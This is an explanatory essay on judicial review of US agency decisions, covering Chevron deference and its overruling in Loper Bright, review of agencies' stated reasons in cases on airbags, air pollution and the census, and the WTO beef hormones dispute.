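The earlier rule came from *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984). In regions with dirty air, the Clean Air Act required a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of pollution. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole factory as one source. Suppose a refinery adds a boiler that emits 100 tons a year and shuts an old one that emitted the same amount. The new boiler needs a permit if each boiler counts as a source, but not if the whole refinery does, because the refinery's total emissions have not risen. An environmental group sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's definition.

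The Court set out two steps. A judge first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the judge had to follow Congress's answer. If the statute did not address the question or was ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if she would have chosen another.

The Court justified deference partly by expertise, since agencies understand complex programmes better than judges do, and partly by accountability, since agencies answer to an elected president. These arguments are separate, and *Chevron* protected an agency's political choices as well as its scientific ones. The EPA's change of definition in 1981, for example, owed more to a new president's wish for lighter regulation than to any new technical finding.

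Later decisions narrowed the rule. *United States v. Mead* (2001) concerned a letter in which the Customs Service classified imported day planners as diaries, which made them taxable. Customs offices issued thousands of these letters a year, and the Court held that they did not qualify for *Chevron* deference. That deference applied only when Congress had given the agency power to make legally binding rules and the agency had used it, usually after public comment or a formal hearing. Courts gave less formal interpretations the weaker respect described in *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent the agency has been.

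Under the major questions doctrine, judges also refused to infer from vague words that Congress had given an agency power over matters of great economic and political importance. The Court used this doctrine in 2022 to reject an EPA plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. The Court had last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts still had to apply the rule.

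### How much difference deference made

Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), the fullest study of those lower courts, covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. Agencies won 71 per cent of the time overall, but the rate varied with the standard the court applied.

| Standard of review | Agency's reading upheld |
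|---|---|
| *Chevron* deference | 77.4% |
| *Skidmore* respect | 56.0% |
| No deference | 38.5% |

Agencies won about 94 per cent of the *Chevron* cases that reached the second step, but only 39 per cent of those that ended at the first. The outcome therefore depended largely on whether the judge found the statute ambiguous.

The gaps in the table reflect more than the effect of deference, because judges had some choice over which standard to apply. They could easily defer to an agency they thought was right, and call the statute clear if they thought the agency was wrong. The agency readings that qualified for *Chevron* had also usually been through public comment, so they may have been better prepared and more likely to win even without deference. Judges' politics also affected outcomes, but Barnett, Boyd and Walker found in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* that politics mattered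 less when courts applied *Chevron*, so the rule probably constrained judges to some extent.

*Deference Realities* (2026) uses language models, checked against experts' coding, to classify outcomes in about 500,000 published cases going back to 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often after courts became more deferential, either in the late 1930s or after *Chevron*. One explanation is that courts lack the time to examine most agency decisions afresh, whatever the formal rule, and that judges who care about a case can usually find a way around the rule.

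A steady win rate could also hide a change in agencies' power. An agency that expects deference may try bolder readings of the law, so it gains power even though it loses as often as before. Counts of blocked projects under the Endangered Species Act have the same weakness. *Deference Realities* estimates best and worst cases for such effects and still concludes that the deference standard probably has little effect on who wins, but nobody can observe the rules that agencies would have written under a different standard.

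### The herring boats

The case that ended *Chevron* concerned who pays for observers on fishing boats. A 1976 law lets regulators require boats to carry observers who collect data for conservation. It makes three groups pay for them, including foreign vessels and the large North Pacific fleet, but does not mention Atlantic herring boats. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service made herring boats pay for some of their observers. The service estimated that an observer would cost up to $710 a day and that the requirement could cut a boat owner's annual returns by up to 20 per cent.

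Herring companies sued in two cases and lost both on appeal. One court found it unclear whether the law allowed the charge and deferred to the service. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, with three justices dissenting, and sent both cases back.

Chief Justice Roberts based the majority opinion on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Act prescribes lenient review of an agency's findings of fact and policy choices but not of questions of law, so Roberts inferred that Congress expected judges to use their own judgment on those. *Chevron* had treated ambiguity in a statute as a sign that Congress meant to leave the choice to the agency. Roberts replied that many ambiguities are accidental and that judges routinely resolve them in cases that involve no agency.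 In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, and judges have the skill to find it.

That argument fits the herring case well, because a marine biologist knows how many observers a fishery needs but has no special insight into whether Congress meant boat owners to pay for them.

Justice Kagan's dissent began with harder examples, such as when a chain of amino acids becomes a "protein", and whether a population of squirrels is "distinct" because it lives apart from others or only if its genes differ. Another law required "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, which had noisy sightseeing aircraft. Regulators took this to mean that at least half the park should be free of aircraft noise for at least three-quarters of the day, though nobody could derive those fractions from the law's wording alone. Kagan argued that Congress knows it will leave such gaps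 and would usually want them filled by an agency that understands the subject and answers to the president.

Roberts answered that the parties and the agency can explain the technical background to the court. This is a good reply to the concern about judges' scientific ignorance, since a judge can learn what an amino acid is. It does not address the Grand Canyon example, where a choice remains even after everyone knows how far the noise carries. But Kagan's accountability argument is awkward for anyone who values agencies mainly for their expertise, because it would also support an agency that changed its reading on a new president's orders.

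### What agencies kept

Congress can still leave a choice to an agency. For example, nuclear companies must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the statute lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define the phrase. Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can also give an agency room. Courts now decide for themselves whether Congress granted discretion and where it ends. Within those limits the agency chooses, and the court checks only that the agency reasoned properly.

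Courts may still give an agency's reading *Skidmore* respect, so a careful and consistent reading may persuade a judge without binding her. The Court noted that an agency's view may be especially useful when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Courts still review agencies' findings of fact leniently. Past rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain in force, including the one on the EPA's bubble policy.

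### Decisions since 2024

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 rulings from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57 per cent. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
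| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |

The new rate is more fairly compared with the overall rate of 71 per cent that Barnett and Walker found under *Chevron* than with their figure of 77.4 per cent, which leaves out cases in which courts declined to apply the rule. With only 91 cases, chance alone could move the new rate by about ten points either way, and the two studies cover different mixes of courts and disputes. Agencies probably win less often than they did, though the fall is smaller than the 77.4 per cent figure suggests.

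Outcomes in the 91 cases resemble those under *Chevron*. Agencies almost always won when the judge found that Congress had given them discretion, much as they used to when the judge found ambiguity, and they usually lost when the judge found the statute clear. Considering the *Skidmore* factors seems to have made little difference. Among the 49 cases in which courts chose the best reading, agencies won 8 of the 15 in which judges considered those factors and 19 of the other 34.

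A Justice Department lawyer said that appeals courts had mostly continued to uphold agencies' readings of statutes after *Loper Bright*, according to Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026). In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation replied to Goodwin and Holm that the Supreme Court's decision was supposed to lower agencies' win rate. Win rates cannot settle that dispute because they do not show whether the agencies deserved to win.

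In the herring rule's first test under the new standard, a federal judge in Rhode Island upheld it again in July 2025, this time without deferring to the agency.

The Federal Communications Commission repeatedly changed its mind about whether broadband is a telecommunications service, which it can regulate strictly, and appeals courts upheld opposite answers in 2016 and 2019. In January 2025 another appeals court decided for itself that broadband is not such a service, so a future commission can no longer reverse that answer simply by offering another reasonable reading of the law. The majority in *Loper Bright* had complained of this kind of instability, but broadband seems to be unusual. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes research by Lisa Bressman and Kevin Stack, who found that agencies rarely reversed a reading once a court had upheld it under *Chevron*.

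### "Protein, or analogous product"

Courts have now considered Kagan's first example under both Chevron and Loper Bright. The law on biological products covers a "protein, or analogous product" used to treat disease. Companies often want their medicines in this category because biological products get 12 years of protection from cheaper copies, compared with five for most new drugs.

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, but scientists do not agree on how long a chain must be to count as a protein. The FDA wanted a clear line, so it defined a protein as a chain of more than 40 alpha amino acids, the type found in natural proteins, with a specific, defined sequence.

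Teva, a drug company, wanted the FDA to reclassify Copaxone, its treatment for multiple sclerosis, as a biological product. The FDA refused because it requires a protein to have a defined sequence, and the chains in Copaxone have no single sequence. A federal court upheld the refusal under *Chevron*, which did not require the judge to decide whether the FDA's definition was the best one. Kramer Levin's *DC District Court Provides Guidance as to the Meaning of Protein* explains that the court found the definition reasonable because it fell within the range of meanings that scientists accept for "protein."

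*Eli Lilly and Company v. Kennedy* (2025), decided by a court in Indiana after *Loper Bright*, concerned Lilly's obesity drug retatrutide. Lilly counted 41 amino acids in the drug, but the FDA found that at most 40 were alpha amino acids, one too few. The judge agreed with the FDA that its regulation counts only alpha amino acids. She did not need to defer to the agency because she thought the regulation was clear.

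Lilly also argued that retatrutide was at least "analogous" to a protein. The FDA replied that a product that failed the definition could not qualify as analogous, because allowing this would defeat the purpose of a clear line. On this point the judge applied *Loper Bright* and rejected the FDA's reading, because the word "analogous" would add nothing if an analogous product had to meet every requirement for a protein. She also noted that in the Copaxone case the FDA had treated a defined sequence as the fundamental property of a protein, but was now relying on length. She told the agency to reconsider. Lilly appealed against the other half of the ruling in February 2026, according to Wasson's commentary *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Kennedy*.

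A judge applying *Chevron* might also have ruled for Lilly on the meaning of "analogous", but only by finding the FDA's reading unreasonable, not merely worse than Lilly's. The retatrutide dispute raises several questions, and the change in the law affects them differently.

| Question | Under *Chevron* | Since *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| How many alpha amino acids does the drug contain? | FDA, if the evidence supports it | FDA, if the evidence supports it |
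| How long must a chain be to count as a protein? | FDA, within reason | The court, unless Congress left the choice to the FDA |
| Can a product that fails the definition be "analogous"? | The court if the statute is clear, otherwise the FDA | The court |

### Where fact and law run together

The first question in the table is about chemistry, so the FDA's expertise is a good reason for a judge to defer to the agency. Expertise is a weak reason to defer on the third question, which is about what Congress wrote, because the FDA's scientists know no more than the judge about what "analogous" means. *Chevron*'s main weakness was that it could require deference on both questions.

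The question about length fits neither description, because neither chemistry nor a close reading of the statute can show that the law should draw the line at 40 amino acids rather than 50. Chemistry can show that a chain of five is too short and that one of 500 is long enough. The FDA chose 40 partly because companies need a rule they can apply. The Indiana judge avoided the problem because the parties disputed how to count to 40, not whether 40 was right.

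Courts had trouble with this boundary long before *Chevron*. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), a railway burned coal from mines that contractors worked for it, and the Supreme Court deferred to the agency on whether that made the railway a "producer" of coal. The *Loper Bright* majority explained *Gray* as a decision about applying a statute to particular facts, but a dissenting justice in *Gray* had pointed out that the facts were undisputed, which left only the meaning of "producer" to decide.

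If a company now directly challenged the 40-unit limit, the court would first have to decide whether Congress had left the choice to the FDA. A general power to issue regulations might not be enough, according to a speaker quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. Without a clearer grant, the judge would have to choose the best length limit for a protein herself, or accept the FDA's figure because she had no better one. Congress could avoid this by adding "as defined by the secretary" to the statute.

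## Judicial review of an agency's reasons

*Loper Bright* ended agencies' power to settle what an unclear statute means, but it left them many choices of fact and policy, such as how much ozone people can safely breathe. Courts review those choices mainly by reading the agency's explanation. A judge who does not know whether the limit should be 70 or 75 parts per billion can still check whether the agency answered the scientists who wanted 70.

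The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". An agency making a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and issue the final version with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. In 1970 Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that courts should intervene when an agency has not taken a "hard look" at the main problems, and agencies now often write statements hundreds of pages long to show that they did.

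### The repeal of the airbag rule

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983). Justice White wrote that a rule is normally invalid if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a product of expertise. The agency must also defend the rule on the reasons it gave when it issued the rule.

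The case concerned passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. In 1977 the transportation department ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically when the door closes. Its safety agency estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, with a new president in office and the car industry in trouble, the agency repealed the order before it took effect.

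The agency's reason had some force. It had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency said it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and would not impose costs of about $1 billion for so little benefit.

All nine justices found this an inadequate reason for abandoning airbags. If detachable belts do not work, the obvious remedy is to require airbags, and the agency had not written one sentence about that option. In court, the industry's lawyers offered objections to airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but White refused to consider these objections because the agency had never raised them.

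The Court split 5–4 on the belts. White noted that a driver must buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Drivers who wore belts only sometimes might therefore start wearing them all the time, and the agency had not considered this. Justice Rehnquist replied for the other four that the agency had expected a small increase and reasonably judged it not worth the cost. He added that a change of president is a perfectly good reason for an agency to reassess its rules. White's point about inertia was sensible, but it was a guess about how drivers behave, which is the agency's subject, and he left the question for the agency to answer.

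President Reagan's administration, which had repealed the order, issued a new one in 1984. According to a Justice Department brief, the new order phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986. It would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seat belt laws by 1989, but they did not. Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991. The ruling very probably changed what the government did, since the same administration reversed itself.

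### Answering the scientific advisers

The Clean Air Act imposes a stricter duty on the EPA when it sets limits on common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of seven independent experts that reviews each limit. If the EPA departs from the committee's recommendations in any important respect, it must explain why, and courts enforce this comply-or-explain rule.

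In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles, which come mostly from burning fuel, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The committee had recommended 13 or 14, partly because studies had linked brief exposure to illness in cities whose annual average was below 15. The EPA replied that its daily limit of 35 would deal with brief exposure. But a city with 14 micrograms in its air every day would meet both limits without reducing its pollution.

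The EPA predicted that when cities cut pollution on their worst days, ordinary days would improve too, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most such cases, noted in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009) that the study behind this prediction attributed the improvement to controls on other pollutants. The court also found that the EPA had dismissed evidence of lung damage in children too hastily, and it sent the limit back to the agency for a better explanation. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) observes that the ruling gave the EPA's own staff, who had also wanted a lower limit, nearly as much prominence as the committee.

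The court left the old limit in force meanwhile so that people kept some protection, according to McGuireWoods' *DC Circuit Remands USEPA’s 2006 PM2.5 NAAQS*. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012, but by then Barack Obama was president, and his officials might have lowered it without the ruling.

The EPA won a similar dispute over ozone. In 2008 it cut the limit from 80 to 75 parts per billion, although a panel of 23 scientists had unanimously recommended between 60 and 70. Some of the evidence for a lower limit came from experiments in which 30 healthy volunteers breathed ozone at 60 parts per billion, and at most six of them lost a tenth or more of their lung function. One of the committee's scientists called the amount of data "pitiful". Studies of whole populations also found harm at low levels, but the EPA doubted that ozone alone was responsible.

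The D.C. Circuit upheld the health limit in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The court said that if the EPA disputes its advisers' science, it must give a sound scientific reason. If it accepts the science but chooses a different limit on policy grounds, it need only explain its policy. The advisers had not made clear whether their range rested on science or policy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* (2013), the court assumed it was policy, on which the EPA's view prevails if the agency explains it rationally. The EPA lost on a second limit, meant to protect crops and trees, because it had not determined how much protection they needed.

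*The Bush Ozone Standards and the D.C. Circuit* predicted that the advisers would learn to write "in our scientific judgment". In the next review they did separate science from policy. They advised that the evidence supported a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion and, as a matter of policy, urged the EPA to go below 70. The EPA chose exactly 70 in 2015, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the health limit in 2019. The advisers' labels had apparently made 70 a firm ceiling while letting the EPA decline the advice to go lower.

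An administrator who does not want to explain a disagreement with the advisers can also replace them, since he appoints all seven. The EPA dismissed the whole committee in 2021 under President Biden, and dismissed its successor in January 2025 under President Trump.

### Greenhouse gases and the choice of reasons

The duty to give reasons also covers some refusals to act. In 2003 the EPA declined to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that it lacked the power and that regulating would be unwise even if it had the power, partly because doing so might weaken the president's position in climate negotiations. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, which required the EPA to regulate any pollutant from cars that it judged dangerous to health or welfare.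 The EPA could not decline for diplomatic reasons, but only for reasons related to whether the gases were dangerous, such as scientific uncertainty too great to allow a judgment.

The ruling left the EPA few defensible ways to avoid finding a danger, though it did not require the agency to find one. In 2009 the EPA issued its endangerment finding, which became the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

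The EPA repealed the finding on 12 February 2026. Its rationale was mainly legal, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The agency now argues that the Act does not authorize vehicle standards meant to address global climate change. The original proposal had also relied on a draft report by five scientists sceptical of mainstream climate science. A federal court found that the group had broken transparency laws, and the EPA said in the final rule that it was not relying on the report.

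A legal argument spares the EPA from having to defend a scientific one against a very large body of evidence, but after *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law. A legal win could also be harder to undo. A later administration could reverse a scientific judgment by giving new reasons, but if the Supreme Court holds that the Act does not give the EPA the power in dispute, only Congress could restore it, as experts told Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate*.

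Health and environmental groups, 24 states and many cities have sued. Most of them asked the court in July to pause the case. In their motion, which Menton (2026) quotes in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, they complain that the EPA also called vehicle limits "futile" and replaced the analysis behind this claim after the public comment period had closed. Menton, who supports the repeal, considers the complaint trivial and the motion a delaying tactic. But the objection is serious if the new analysis used undisclosed data, because commenters can test only what the agency has published. On 5 October 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal while they challenge it, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*.

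### A reason nobody believed

Courts usually presume that an agency's stated reason is its real one and do not question officials about their motives. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known exception. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Census Bureau's experts advised him that existing government records would give better figures at lower cost, and that the question would discourage some households from replying.

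Chief Justice Roberts and four conservative colleagues held that Ross could reasonably reject this advice because the experts' forecasts were uncertain and weighing the risk was his job. Roberts then joined the four liberal justices in setting the decision aside because the stated reason was contrived. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question from the time he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department made the request only after Ross's department had approached it. The administration dropped the question two weeks after the ruling, with the census forms due at the printer.

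Ross lost because his staff's emails showed that they had searched for a justification. Without that evidence, the court would probably have accepted the same explanation, since a majority had found the decision itself reasonable.

### Environmental review

A court that can always ask for more explanation can hold up a project indefinitely. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects but not to choose the greenest option. The federal railway board's study ran to more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit wanted more on the drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil at its destination.

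The Supreme Court reversed this without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, told courts to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail a study needs and which effects it covers, and held that agencies need not study separate projects upstream or downstream. He added that a flaw in the study is not necessarily a reason to block the project. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what others might do with the oil.

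The Court has not always been this lenient. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices suspended an EPA plan to cut pollution that drifts across state borders, because the agency had not properly answered a comment about what would happen if some states dropped out. The opinion as first released repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) instead of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. The error did not affect the reasoning, but it illustrates why judges prefer to check whether an agency answered a comment rather than whether the answer was right.

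### What happens after an agency loses

*To the Chevron Station* (1990), by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, followed up cases that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies and reported that the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40 per cent of them. Many of these cases concerned decisions about particular people or companies. In 2000, William Jordan examined 71 cases about general rules and found that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). The findings are compatible because an agency can make a substantial concession and still get most of the policy it wanted.

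Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that fear of the courts had "ossified" rulemaking. Agencies, he wrote, spend years preparing for every possible objection, or avoid rules and issue informal guidance instead. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the car safety agency, after early defeats in court, turned from setting standards to ordering recalls, which were easier to defend but did less for safety.

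Jason and Susan Yackee tested the claim with data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They conclude in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) that agencies issue many rules fairly quickly, and that procedural requirements may speed them up, though less so for proposals that have already been pending a long time. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), they examined Interior Department rules going back to 1950 and again found little sign of a serious problem.

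Richard Pierce disputed their choice of data, period and yardstick. His reply, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, relies instead on the many specialists in particular agencies who regard ossification as a serious problem. These specialists know the agencies well, but people whose projects have stalled are also inclined to blame the courts. The better objection is that most federal rules are routine, so an average is a poor guide to the few that industries fight over. Review probably does not slow rulemaking in general, but it could still considerably delay major contested rules. Even for those rules, courts are only one cause of delay. The government first proposed passive restraints in 1969, and they began to reach all new cars 17 years later. Most of that time passed while successive secretaries and Congress changed their minds.

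### How to write reasons that pass

A court that cannot judge the science can still check the agency's reasoning for gaps. The judges in the particle case could see without medical training that the EPA had drawn a conclusion about one pollutant from controls on others. Judges can also compare an explanation with what the agency wrote last time, as the judge who suspended the new childhood vaccine schedule did, or notice that an obvious alternative is missing. These checks don't establish whether the limit is right, and the D.C. Circuit acknowledged in *Mississippi* that the evidence might have supported a different one.

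Competent lawyers can fill gaps of this kind without changing the decision. They discuss each alternative before rejecting it, answer every substantial comment, list the weaknesses of unwelcome studies and describe any remaining disagreement with the advisers as a matter of policy. For example, Lisa Jackson, who ran the EPA under Obama, wrote in 2011 that the ozone limit of 75 parts per billion was not legally defensible on the evidence. She proposed to lower it, but Obama told her to withdraw the proposal. Government lawyers then defended the limit in court with the explanation written in 2008, and won.

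Expert staff still need a long time to write such an explanation, and some may put their disagreement on the record. This gives an agency some reason to prefer decisions its own experts can defend, though that reason is weaker if an AI system can draft the explanation instead.

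## Trade law's demand for scientific evidence, and the beef hormones dispute

Domestic courts check the reasons their own country's agencies give. Since 1995 a treaty has also let governments challenge the science behind foreign food rules that keep out their exports. The best-known dispute under the treaty is over the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU lost the case in 1998 but accepted trade sanctions rather than lift the ban.

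### How a voluntary standard gains force

The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement applies to every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It covers rules that protect people from unsafe food, and animals and plants from pests and disease. Article 2.2, as printed in FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, forbids governments from maintaining such rules "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 requires governments to base such rules on a risk assessment.

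The agreement also gives weight to international standards. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body of governments run jointly by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization, sets the standards for food, including limits on traces of veterinary drugs in meat. No country has to adopt these limits, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1995), but they affect how easily a government can defend its own rules.

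| A government's food rule | Position under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Conforms to the international standard (Article 3.2) | Presumed lawful |
| Stricter than the standard (Article 3.3) | Lawful if a risk assessment supports it |
| Provisional, because the evidence is insufficient (Article 5.7) | Lawful for a reasonable time, while the government seeks more evidence |

A government that adopts the Codex standard therefore doesn't need to produce its own scientific evidence. One that wants a stricter rule may have to defend its evidence before a WTO panel, which takes advice from scientists, and risks tariffs on its exports if it loses. In effect, the standard has default force across borders. It mainly constrains governments that want stricter rules, because exporters seldom complain that a country's food rules are too lax.

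### The vote on hormones

Many North American farmers give their cattle hormones to make them grow faster on less feed. The dispute concerned three natural hormones (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone, zeranol and melengestrol acetate). In the late 1980s a committee of scientists that advises FAO and the World Health Organization reviewed all of these except melengestrol acetate and found them safe if farmers used them properly. It considered limits unnecessary for the natural hormones but proposed them for trenbolone and zeranol, such as 2 micrograms per kilogram of muscle.

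Codex considered these proposals in Rome in July 1995. The EU wanted to wait for a scientific conference it was holding later that year. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, delegates debated at length whether to decide on the existing science alone or also consider matters other than health. They narrowly refused to wait. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the standard passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer complained that a secret vote contradicted Codex's promise of more transparency and cast doubt on the value of its standards.

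At the same session, delegates postponed a decision on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk, although the same scientific committee had cleared it too. The decision was still pending in 2012, when Codex voted on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes animals leaner. The US Department of Agriculture reported that this time the EU asked for the secret ballot (USDA 2012).

| Vote in Codex | For | Against |
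|---|---|---|
| Postpone the growth hormones, 1995 | 28 | 31 |
| Adopt the growth hormone standard, 1995 (secret) | 33 | 29 |
| Postpone bovine somatotropin, 1995 | 33 | 31 |
| Adopt ractopamine limits, 2012 (secret) | 69 | 67 |

Governments could accept the toxicology and still object to a drug that mainly benefits producers, or they could vote with their trade interests, so close votes do not mean that scientists were evenly divided. A Codex standard rests on a scientific finding, but it gains legal weight only through the political decision to adopt it. If two of the 33 supporters had changed sides in 1995, the vote would have been tied and the exporters would have had no standard to cite.

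Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, argues that Codex once resembled a club of food safety officials who worked by consensus, but that the prospect of trade disputes has overshadowed it since the WTO gave its standards a legal role. This seems right, because delegates had less reason to fight over a standard when any government could ignore it without consequences.

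### Why the ban failed

European restrictions on hormones in livestock date from 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014). They followed a scandal over hormone residues in Italian baby food. In 1988 the European Community banned the use of hormones to promote growth in livestock in all its member states, and from 1989 it barred imports of meat from treated cattle. The United States and Canada took the dispute to the WTO in 1996.

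In August 1997 a WTO panel ruled against the ban. Article 3.1 requires governments to "base" their rules on Codex standards, and the panel held that this meant the rules must conform to those standards. The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, rejected this reading in January 1998. It said the panel had turned recommendations into binding norms, and that it would need much clearer treaty language before concluding that governments had agreed to that. It also held that a country complaining about a stricter rule must first make a case against it.

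The EU still lost, because it had no risk assessment that reasonably supported the ban. Most of the scientific reports it relied on had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. The work it cited by the International Agency for Research on Cancer showed only that such hormones can cause cancer in general, not that the traces left in meat do. George Lucier, one of the panel's scientific advisers, estimated that the added oestrogen would cause between zero and one case of cancer per million people. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not studied residues in meat himself.

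The EU's argument about misuse was stronger. The reports assumed good veterinary practice, but farmers might give too much of a hormone or inject it in the wrong place, and inspectors might not notice. The panel had excluded such dangers from risk assessment because it considered them a matter of policy rather than science. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that a risk assessment can cover dangers in the world "where people live and work and die". But the EU had never properly assessed these dangers.

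There was almost no evidence on melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada declined to supply safety data, which they said were confidential, and the EU lost on this hormone too because it had no assessment of it. This result seems harsh on the importing country. In *Eisai*, the English court made NICE hand over its working model so that the company could test it, whereas here the exporters kept their data secret and won. The EU might have defended this part of the ban as provisional under Article 5.7, but it had told the panel that it was not relying on that article.

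The panel had also suspected protectionism, partly because the EU let farmers feed piglets carbadox, an additive known to cause cancer. The Appellate Body agreed that the EU could not justify treating carbadox more leniently than the hormones. But it found that the ban reflected real public anxiety about cancer and black-market drugs, and noted that European farmers could not use the hormones either. It accepted that the ban was sincere but still ruled against the EU.

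### The price of keeping the ban

The EU did not comply by the deadline of 13 May 1999. WTO arbitrators estimated that the ban cost American exporters $116.8 million a year. On 26 July the WTO authorized retaliation, and the United States imposed 100 per cent duties on European goods with the same annual trade value, according to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a case summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The WTO also authorized Canada to retaliate for C$11.3 million.

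Even if the EU had lost all of that trade, the loss would have been about a third of a dollar a year for each of its roughly 375 million people. The burden fell on the makers of products such as Roquefort cheese and Dijon mustard, who had nothing to do with hormones. The EU accepted the sanctions and kept the ban, so the sanctions were in effect the price of an override, as in Lohmann's model of central banking. Legally they were not a fee, because WTO rules treat retaliation as temporary and the duty to comply continues.

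The amount of retaliation allowed depends on the exports lost, not on how weak the science is. A groundless ban therefore costs a government little if it affects little trade, and a cautious rule with respectable evidence can be very expensive if a panel rejects it. Retaliation works best for large economies, since a small country that restricts imports from the EU may hurt its own consumers more than European exporters.

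### New evidence and a second ruling

The EU meanwhile commissioned 17 studies to find the evidence it had lacked. Between 1999 and 2002, its scientific committee concluded that oestradiol causes cancer and that the data on the other five hormones were too limited to set a safe intake. In 2003 the EU made the ban on oestradiol permanent and called the ban on the others provisional, this time relying on Article 5.7. It then argued that it had complied and that the sanctions should end. The United States and Canada replied that the new studies did not support the ban.

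In March 2008 a panel found fault with both sides. According to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008), the Appellate Body reversed most of the panel's conclusions that October, in its longest decision to that date. One reason for the reversal was that two of the panel's scientific advisers had helped write the international assessments that the EU was disputing, so they were in effect judging criticism of their own work.

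The Appellate Body also held that the panel should not have decided which scientists were right. A panel should ask only whether the government's evidence comes from qualified and respected sources, meets scientific standards of rigour and reasonably supports the measure. Under that test, two governments can lawfully reach opposite conclusions from the same literature.

The Appellate Body lacked the findings it needed to decide whether the new ban was lawful. It let the sanctions continue and told the parties to bring another case. The EU began one in December 2008, but a deal in May 2009 suspended it, so no WTO ruling has settled whether the EU's newer evidence supports its ban.

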